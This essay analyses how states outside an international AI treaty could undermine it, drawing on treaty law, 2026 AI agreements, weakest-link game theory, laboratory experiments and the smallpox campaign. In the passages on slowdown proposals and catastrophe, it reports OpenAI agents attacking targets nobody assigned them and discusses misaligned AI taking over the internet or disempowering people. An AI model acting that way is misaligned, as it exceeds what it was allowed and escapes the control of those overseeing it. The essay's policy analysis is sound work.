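# How states that stay outside can undermine international AI treaties: the weakest-link problem

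## AI agreements and the states outside them

The weakest-link problem in AI governance is the possibility that a few states outside an international agreement could undo the restraint of all the states inside it. A treaty binds only the states that accept it. If a single badly run AI project could harm people in every country, including countries that had agreed never to build such a thing, then a treaty that 190 states keep could still fail because of one state that never joined.

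### Joining, leaving and staying out

Most of the rules here come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, accept and end their treaties. A state usually signs a treaty first, which announces its support and its intention to seek approval at home. In most cases it becomes a party, meaning a state that has consented to the treaty's obligations, only when it ratifies. Ratification is the formal act of consent, and it often has to wait for a vote in parliament. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the first AI treaty, explains that signature is more than a political gesture but falls short of full legal commitment.

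A state that did not sign a treaty can often join later by acceding, which replaces signature and ratification with a single step. A party can also become a non-party by withdrawing, either under the treaty's own terms, which commonly require some months' notice, or with the consent of all the other parties.

States outside a treaty are a problem because, under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Parties may still bargain with an outsider, pay it or refuse to trade with it, but they cannot claim that it has breached the treaty. As a partial exception, a treaty rule can come to bind non-parties as custom once states in general follow it and regard it as law, but no such custom restricts AI development.

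People often confuse participation, compliance and coverage. Participation means which states have joined a treaty. India, for example, has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Compliance means whether the states that joined do what they promised. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. Coverage is the share of the dangerous activity, or of the capacity for it, that the rules apply to. Suppose 150 countries ratified a cap on large AI projects while the two countries with most of the world's AI chips stayed out. Participation would be high, but coverage would be poor. A treaty between only those two countries would have very low participation but would cover most of the activity.

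### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers from universities, think tanks and industry introduced the term in a July 2023 white paper, as some of them recalled in Lawfare. They used it for models whose abilities could severely threaten public safety. Developers train such a model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing those numbers to improve the outputs. This takes compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI, which people measure in operations (FLOP) or in numbers of specialised chips.

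Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work, but American officials now use the word more broadly. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for artificial intelligence in general. A US statement about "SI" may therefore concern ordinary software.

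### What governments have signed

The first AI treaty written to be legally binding is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Two years later, it is still not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, but only one ratification, by the EU, dated 15 May 2026. That ratification counts as one of the five, but not towards the three needed from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

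According to LexBlog, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if enough states had ratified on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027. The United States has signed but not ratified. China, Russia and India have not signed, though any state may ask to join, subject to the signatories' unanimous approval.

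Ratification has been slow partly because of ordinary parliamentary business. According to Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh also argues that governments get much of the benefit when they sign, because they can present themselves as supporters of the first binding AI treaty without yet changing much at home. Some governments may also be in no hurry for the treaty to enter into force, since that would create a conference of the parties, a standing forum to interpret the text and monitor how members apply it.

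The convention would cover little even if every state joined. It exempts AI for national security and lets governments avoid applying its rules to private firms, as The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* points out. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. Ukraine has used this option in its declaration, choosing to take "other appropriate measures" for private entities that the convention does not otherwise cover, whereas Norway has undertaken to apply the convention's principles to private actors. The gap is large because private companies build most frontier models. The convention also sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

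Military AI has a separate and weaker instrument, a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. In February 2026, 85 states attended a summit in Spain on responsible military AI, and 35 of them signed the declaration. The United States and China declined, according to the Reuters report in Asia Financial. At the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, around 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed a softer text. Support fell as the wording grew more concrete, though delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones who have them.

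China has put its effort into its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with headquarters in the city. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Neither the United States nor any EU member is among the named founders, and this list accounts for all but one of the 29. China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance, which falls short of a promise to build less AI.

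The statement that deals most directly with frontier AI is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it at the launch. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

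The call uses the word "explore", though. It creates no agency and names no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the launch list.

France did sign a successor seven weeks later. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI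 safety and security* adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments. A promise from OpenAI or Anthropic covers far more frontier development than one from Bahrain's government, but a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it likes.

None of these five instruments has both the United States and China among its known signatories.

### The slowdown proposals

Some of the 2026 proposals for international oversight of AI came from companies that build frontier AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said earlier in the year that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in calling for an international watchdog, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

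In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He cited the fact that AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had assigned to them. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

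His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. The third step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He uses "pacing" to mean that training and technical progress continue, but with enough time for companies to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that they have done so.

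Concern about foreign rivals shapes this plan. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Fear of outsiders is therefore already limiting what potential treaty members will offer, years before any treaty exists.

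The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the plan governs a closed group of states while the dangers are global, since a failure of control would hit members and non-members alike.

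The White House has responded with a voluntary accord on safety measures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied in an open letter that voluntary commitments are not enough. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that their main request was for an international body to set containment standards for AI with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents.

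### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News reported no major breakthroughs. The headline of a 2 October article in The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), suggests that the signals were mixed again within a week.

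Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as wanting the two countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Udinmwen stresses in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

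The US and China kept competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the contest for AI supremacy, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. A hotline and a principle about weapons could prevent a disaster and are worth having, but they don't limit what either country builds.

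### No binding limit yet

As of December 2026, no binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI. None of the agreements described above would do so even if every state joined. A treaty that would limit it exists only as a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

Before the autumn summits, analysts at the London think tank Chatham House gave reasons to expect this to last. The United States hosts many of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no incentive to restrict them by treaty. China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to training processes and confidential model weights (the numbers that training produces). The analysts thought a serious system of governance may emerge only after a crisis. The autumn talks show more willingness than they found, but neither the incident channel nor the Shenzhen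 understanding has required Washington to restrain its companies or Beijing to admit an inspector.

Suppose instead that the United States and China ratified a treaty capping frontier development, and most other states joined. A few would very likely still stay out, to avoid the burden of complying, to arm themselves, to bargain for better terms or to sell access to their territory. How much would their absence matter?

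## Goods that depend on the smallest contribution

How much a few absent states matter depends on how countries' efforts combine. Sometimes the efforts add up, and it makes little difference if a small country does nothing. In other cases everyone is only as safe as the least careful country makes them, so one absent state can waste the work of all the others. Economists study this difference in the theory of public goods. These are benefits, such as clean air, that reach people whether or not they helped to pay, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others.

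### The island and its dykes

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the standard illustration, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer published in 1983. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each inhabitant builds a dyke along a stretch of the coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so everyone's protection equals the height of that one dyke:

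Q = min(q1, q2, ..., qn)

Here q1 is the height the first islander builds, q2 the height the second builds, and so on, while Q is the protection they all get. A weakest-link good is any shared benefit where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. If three islanders build 10, 10 and 2 metres, they all have 2 metres of protection, and the first two have each wasted 8 metres.

The same three contributions give very different results under other rules.

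| Type of good | What everyone gets | With contributions of 10, 10 and 2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | The smallest contribution | 2 | Eradicating polio |
| Weaker-link | An average that leans towards the smallest, such as n/(1/q1 + ... + 1/qn) | About 4.3 | Keeping a crop pest from spreading |
| Summation | The total, q1 + ... + qn | 22 | Slowing climate change |
| Best-shot | The largest contribution | 10 | Deflecting an asteroid |

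The polio, climate and asteroid examples come from Anomaly's *Why Cooperate?* (2009), a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett. Polio survives if any one country fails to eliminate it. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate much whatever they do, and a single country with a good enough missile could deflect an asteroid for the whole world. The ozone layer, which the Montreal Protocol protects, is a summation good, like the climate.

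With a weaker-link good, extra effort from the smallest contributor helps most, but extra effort from the others still helps a little. Under the formula in the table, the reluctant islander can raise everyone's protection from 4.3 to 5.6 by adding one metre, while a careful islander who goes from 10 metres to 11 adds only about 0.06. Many problems that people describe as weakest-link are probably weaker-link, which makes them somewhat easier to solve. Arce and Sandler (2001) show in *Transnational Public Goods* that for weaker-link goods, countries can design self-enforcing arrangements that leave everyone better off than any outcome they would reach separately.

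Brooks objects more basically that the island isn't really a weakest-link case. An islander who wants more protection than his neighbour can build a wall along the inland edge of his property as well as along the shore. If two people split a square island, each has two side-lengths of coast, and the inner wall adds a third. The careful owner pays 50% more and no longer depends on the neighbour. Brooks finds that people in other textbook examples could also avoid depending on the weakest member. Wartime convoys left stragglers behind rather than moving at the speed of the slowest ship, as the example assumes, and the liner Queen Mary crossed most of the Atlantic alone because it was too fast for submarines.

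The objection is a good one, but it does not remove the problem. Inner walls cost money, and Brooks himself calculates that the two owners would save a fifth of the total by agreeing on a single wall round the coast. He does show that a shared danger creates a weakest-link good only if the careful have no affordable way to protect themselves separately. Whether this is true of AI is one of the things to check before applying the idea there.

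### The least interested state sets the level

Suppose no such escape exists. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) defines each state's payoff as its benefit from the shared level minus the cost of its own contribution, or V = B(Q) − C(q).

In an example with three states, A and B value each unit of the good at 10, and C values it at 2. Contributing q costs a state q²/2, so a small increase from q costs q per unit. Each state therefore wants everybody's contribution to rise until q equals the value it puts on a unit. A and B want everybody to contribute 10, while C wants everybody to contribute 2.

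Suppose that all three contribute 1. None gains by contributing more, because the others still hold the level at 1, or by contributing less, because that would lower the level for itself too. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. It is also an equilibrium for all three to contribute 0, or any other equal amount up to 2. Above 2, C prefers to cut back, and A and B have no reason to stay higher than C.

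All three states prefer the same equilibrium. At a level of 0, nobody gets anything. At 1, A and B each get a payoff of 9.5 and C gets 1.5. At 2, the payoffs are 18, 18 and 2. Caparrós and Finus assume that states will reach the best equilibrium, here Q = 2. A and B would prefer a higher level, but they can't reach it without C, so C, the state that cares least, sets the level for all three.

C is not free-riding in the usual sense, because a state that contributes nothing to a weakest-link good also gets nothing from it. With a summation good, C could contribute nothing and still benefit from what A and B provide. For this reason, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to free-ride least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods. Their experiments, in which players moved one after another,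 strongly confirmed this.

### Which treaties hold together

Caparrós and Finus model treaty-making as a two-stage game to see what a treaty could add. Every state first decides whether to join. The parties then choose the contributions that maximize their combined payoff, while each non-party maximizes its own.

A treaty is internally stable if no party would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no non-party would do better by joining. Let V(S) be a state's payoff when the set of parties is S. Internal stability requires V(S) to be at least V(S without that state) for every party, and external stability requires V(S) to be at least V(S with that state) for every non-party. The test assumes that when a state leaves, the remaining parties stay together and choose a new level. This is the mildest punishment they could inflict, so the test, if anything, underestimates how stable treaties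 are. But the model covers only participation, and its assumption that parties contribute and pay what they promised makes treaties look more stable.

Identical states all want the same level of contribution and can reach it separately, so any treaty among them is stable but changes nothing.

When states differ, a treaty can raise the level of the good only if the least interested state joins, because that state's contribution sets the level. But a higher level would cost that state more than it would gain, so it does better outside the treaty. Without transfers between states, therefore, the only stable treaties are those that leave the level unchanged.

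If the keener states can pay the reluctant ones, however, there is always at least one stable treaty that raises the level and leaves every state better off than with no treaty.

Here are the payoffs of A, B and C, before any transfers, under three arrangements.

| | No treaty (Q = 2) | A and C join (Q = 6) | All three join (Q = 22/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 42 | 46.4 |
| B | 18 | 42 | 46.4 |
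| C | 2 | −6 | −12.2 |
| Total | 38 | 78 | 80.7 |

The best level for the three together is 22/3, or about 7.3. Their combined benefits are 22Q and their combined costs are 3Q²/2, so the difference is largest when 3Q = 22. Raising Q from 2 to this level would leave C about 14.2 worse off. A and B would together gain about 56.9, so they could compensate C in full and still be 42.7 better off.

Getting both A and B to pay C is harder. If they split the 14.2 equally, B ends up with about 39.3. If B leaves the treaty, A and C have a combined benefit of 12Q and a combined cost of Q², so they choose Q = 6. B matches that level, pays C nothing and ends up with 42. A could do the same. To keep all three inside, the treaty would have to give A and B at least 42 each and C at least 2, for a total of 86. Only 80.7 is available, so no division of the money can make full membership stable.

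A treaty between A and C is stable. It raises the level to 6, and the three states together get 40 of the 42.7 that full cooperation would bring. A has to pay C at least 8 to make up for its loss, which leaves A with up to 34, compared with 18 without a treaty. B contributes 6 units like the others but leaves A to compensate C, so free-riding returns in the form of not sharing the compensation. A treaty between A and B is also stable but achieves nothing, because C stays outside and the level remains at 2.

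Full membership becomes stable if one state receives most of the benefit. Suppose A's benefit is 18Q and B's and C's are 2Q each, so the total is the same as before. The joint gain from full cooperation is again 42.7, but if A leaves, the level drops back to 2 and A's payoff falls from 105.1 to 34. Compensating B and C costs A 28.4, which is less than it would lose by leaving, so it pays them.

Caparrós and Finus prove more generally that large treaties are most likely to hold when the reluctant states are all about equally reluctant and one state is far keener than the rest. A single very reluctant state makes a large treaty less likely to hold. They also find that a stable treaty may achieve little. In one of their examples, four states have benefits of b(10Q − Q²/2), with b equal to 4, 5, 5 and 10, and the same costs as above. Full membership is stable, but it raises the level only from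 8 to about 8.6 and the joint payoff by less than half of one per cent. Cooperation holds in this example because there is so little to gain from it. Barrett had noticed this pattern in summation models and called it the paradox of cooperation. For weakest-link goods it is only a tendency, since in the example with one very keen state a stable treaty brings a large gain.

Summation goods are harder in a different way. Models that descend from Barrett's 1994 paper usually predict small treaties, as a simple example shows. Suppose that many identical states each value every unit of the total at 1, contributions add up, and contributing q again costs q²/2. A state acting alone contributes 1. In a treaty with k parties, each contributes k because it takes the others' benefit into account. A party that leaves cuts its own cost by (k² − 1)/2, but the total falls by 2(k − 1) because the remaining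 parties also contribute less. With three parties, the saving and the loss are both 4, so nobody gains by leaving. With four, the saving is 7.5 and the loss is 6, so a party gains by leaving. In this example, no treaty with more than three parties can last, however many states there are.

The weakest-link problem is less hopeless than it sounds because, although one small state can hold everybody back, the others can see which state it is and what it would take to bring it in.

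### Whether people reach the good outcome

All this assumes that players settle on the best available equilibrium. In laboratory experiments they often don't, and whether they do depends heavily on the size of the group.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published the classic experiment in 1990. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Students at Texas A&M University repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

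The players in this game had no conflict of interest, since everyone did best if all chose 7. Yet in groups of 14 to 16, choices varied widely at first and then fell. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of the students had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96 per cent chose the highest effort, so the students had evidently understood the rules. When effort cost 10 cents a unit again, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest level within five rounds.

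Pairs did much better if they stayed together. With the same payoffs as the large groups, 90 per cent of the students in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the pairs every round, effort showed no clear trend.

A rough calculation shows why group size matters so much. If a player is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects the others to do the same, choosing 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is at least one half. In a pair, the other player therefore has to be at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 has to be about 95 per cent likely to do so, and in a group of 190 the figure rises to 99.6 per cent. Players who know that they all want the same outcome can still give up on it because they fear that someone else will choose 1.

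Unlike silent students in an experiment, governments negotiate for years, know one another's records and can make their own commitments conditional on other countries' ratifications. Several newer experiments suggest that these advantages help. In Avoyan and Ramos's *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, players of the same kind of game could talk and gradually bind themselves to what they said, and they earned much more than players whose talk was non-binding. In *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, by Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), players could form an institution. They did, and contributions rose but still fell short of the best level.

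Uncertainty about how much is enough is especially harmful when the outcome depends on the smallest contribution. In *All It Takes Is One* (2021), players needed to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it lay. The uncertainty had no effect on contributions when they were added together, but under the weakest-link rule it made groups much more likely to fall short, because nobody could make up for one player's low contribution. Non-binding pledges made groups more likely to reach the threshold, especially under the weakest-link rule.

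Group size is still a concern, however. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that people almost never managed to set up an institution once groups grew from four members to eight or twelve. They used an ordinary public-good game, so the result may not fully apply here, but even eight states would be a very small number for an international treaty.

### Paying the weak link

In the model, transfers work perfectly. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, tested how well people manage them. They put 140 students in New Zealand into pairs, each made up of a rich and a poor "country" with 10 units between them, and had each pair play 30 rounds. In every round, the players could first give each other aid, and each then divided what was left between private consumption and their own public project. The smaller of the two projects set the benefit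 for both. Some pairs could give cash, which the recipient was free to consume. Others could only give in kind, directly to the recipient's project, and a few could choose between the two.

With sensible aid the public good should have reached 3. It stayed below that in every version of the game.

| Starting wealth (rich and poor) | Average level with cash | Average level with aid in kind |
|---|---|---|
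| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

Cash did better when the two players were fairly equal, because it led to fewer mismatched contributions. When one was much poorer, aid in kind did better. The poor players often consumed part of the cash, and the rich gave a little less than they should have. Even in the more equal pairs, rich players who had the choice mostly gave in kind (212 times, against 67 for cash), although cash would have been better for both players. Lei and colleagues suspect that donors liked to control how their money was spent.

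Every version of the experiment allowed aid, so the results do not directly measure its effect, but the payoffs give a fair idea. In the very unequal pairs, the poor player could have afforded a contribution of only 1 without help, so a level of 2.5 or more owes a lot to the transfers. In the more equal pairs, the poor player would have chosen 2 anyway, and the aid added little.

These poor players were unable to contribute more, while C in the earlier example was unwilling. Equipment and staff can help a state that lacks the means, but a state that doesn't care about the good needs an incentive it does value, most obviously money.

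### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication involved both kinds of weak link. The virus lived only in humans, so it would die out once every country had stopped its spread. Until then, it could return from any country where it was still spreading. In 1967, when the World Health Organization began its intensified campaign, smallpox was still endemic in 31 countries and infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year.

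Countries that still had smallpox could easily undo the work of those that had eliminated it. Bangladesh was free of the disease by 1970, but refugees returning from camps in India after the war of independence brought it back, and the country did not eliminate it again until late 1975. Yugoslavia had gone four decades without a case when a pilgrim who had passed through Iraq returned with the virus in 1972. It infected 175 people and killed 35, and the authorities vaccinated about 18 million people to stop it.

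Rich countries did have an inner wall against smallpox of the kind Brooks describes, made up of vaccination and checks on travellers, but it was expensive. The United States had had no smallpox cases since 1949, yet in 1968 it still spent about $150 million on keeping the disease out. Countries could only end these measures completely once the virus was gone everywhere.

Ethiopia came close to being the model's least interested state. The smallpox strain there was mild, killing around one patient in a hundred, and the government cared more about malaria. It started a national smallpox programme only in 1971, with much of the money from abroad. Ethiopia had its last case in August 1976, but by then nomads had carried the virus into Somalia, where more than 3,000 people caught it the following year. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca,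 in October 1977.

The campaign, from 1967 to 1979, cost about $300 million. Foreign donors provided roughly $98 million, and the infected countries paid the rest. The United States financed much of the work in western and central Africa, and the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine. All the foreign money came to less than the United States had spent on protecting itself in 1968 alone, so the campaign was a bargain for rich countries. Even so, most of their governments were slow to contribute and, like state B, left others to pay. In 1966 the WHO's members approved a special budget of just $2.4 million a year, and the proposal passed with two votes to spare.

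The campaign succeeded on so little money largely because the infected countries wanted it to. India and Bangladesh were losing thousands of people a year to smallpox and had more to gain than any donor. Some governments ranked smallpox below other diseases, and some could not reach their own villages, but none of them was better off with an epidemic at home, so donors never had to compensate a country for giving up the virus.

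## Whether one state outside can defeat an AI treaty

Smallpox could come back from any country that still had it. Many people who want an AI treaty think dangerous AI would behave the same way, so that one country left outside could undo the whole effort. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm from dangerous AI crosses borders.
2. A single project is enough to cause it.
3. A state outside the treaty could host such a project.
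4. The parties could not stop it from outside.
5. The treaty therefore protects everyone no better than its worst gap allows.

### Harm that crosses borders

AI can do damage abroad because it works over the internet. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei involved a separate company, Hugging Face, though they hurt nobody and did little damage. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), scientists describe AI as a technology that borders do not stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives AI's reach across borders as a reason to prefer international agreements to domestic regulation.

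A lot of AI harm stays in the country where it starts. If an Indian bank's software wrongly refuses loans, nobody in Brazil suffers. A country may also be able to protect itself, as Brooks's careful islander did with an inner wall. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues for helping Americans stay ahead in finding and fixing weak points in their networks, rather than having them slow down while others continue.

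Defences could work against hackers, up to a point. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about relying on defence because some weapons, such as biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes AI systems that could overpower a country's national security institutions, and defences would be least useful against these.

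### Whether one project is enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, firmly believes that if one careless project outside the treaty became able to cause human extinction, it would make all the parties' sacrifices useless.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a system far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, could disempower everyone, wherever it was built. Nobody can give a model a goal by editing the numbers that training produces, or say with confidence why it made a particular choice. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals through long tasks.

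The evidence for this comes partly from misbehaviour in current models and partly from expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replies that three years after an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, humans are still around and unemployment is only 4.3%. This is a fair answer to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but it is weak evidence about far more capable systems.

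A better objection is that the premise treats a possible catastrophe as certain. Superintelligence may be harder to build than its developers expect, a badly made system might fail harmlessly, and other countries' AI might help contain one that went wrong. In that case a single project has some probability of causing a catastrophe, and the size of that probability is what matters.

### Whether an outsider could build it, and would want to

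Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would last longer, but they expect the next closest developer to overtake both countries, probably within a couple of years.

Most countries are far from that position today because they have very few of the chips. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%, which leaves about 5% for all other countries.

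A state with enough chips might still choose not to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no government that understood the danger would want to build it, because its leaders would die along with everyone else. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them.

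They accept that a state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse, but a foreign government may not agree. If the government would gain nothing by holding back, the gamble at 95 to 5 looks worthwhile unless it considers catastrophe at least 19 times as bad as success is good (0.95 divided by 0.05). If the chance of catastrophe is 15%, that threshold drops to about 5.7 times.

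The 15% comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Each state's choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a loss of control would be, and how certain it is that superintelligence is possible. Both states pause if they consider a loss of control bad enough, and both race if they are nearly level and fear defeat more than a loss of control. In some cases both would prefer a joint pause, but only if each can trust the other to keep it.

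The outcome most like a holdout is the one Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. The parties to a treaty could face such a rival even if they were entirely right about the danger, because the rival's choice depends on its own view of the danger.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* takes this to mean that a rival stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls. That slightly overstates the point, since computing power is part of the gap between the two states in the model. But it shows a weakness in Amodei's plan, which, by the newspaper's count, has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

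### Whether the parties could stop it

The Washington Free Beacon counts five recognised nuclear-armed states when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more countries that have acquired the bomb since. AI may be harder to police. Anthropic warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

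The same nuclear history supports the other side. The Free Beacon credits American power far more than the treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, mostly because it protected allies who might otherwise have built their own. If so, strong states can influence what others build without relying on a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential developers or hold them back.

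Large training runs would also be hard to hide. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* concedes that training a small model on a single computer may go unnoticed. But an evader who wanted to go significantly beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that they were doing something else.

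Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is tolerable because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If a single AI project were enough to cause a catastrophe, the parties to an AI treaty could not accept even one such failure.

### How the risks combine

Suppose each state outside a treaty has some chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year: p1 for the first state, p2 for the second, and so on. The world gets through the year safely only if every one of them avoids it. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of avoiding it multiply, and the total risk is:

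1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

Now take eleven states, one with a 20% annual chance of causing a catastrophe and ten with a 0.1% chance each. Assume that a state adds no risk once it joins the treaty.

| States still outside | Risk in one year | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 20.8% | 68.8% |
| Only the 20% state | 20% | 67.2% |
| Only the ten 0.1% states | 1% | 4.9% |

Persuading the ten states to join would reduce the annual risk by less than one percentage point, while persuading only the one would reduce it by almost 20 points. The number of members is therefore a poor way to judge such a treaty.

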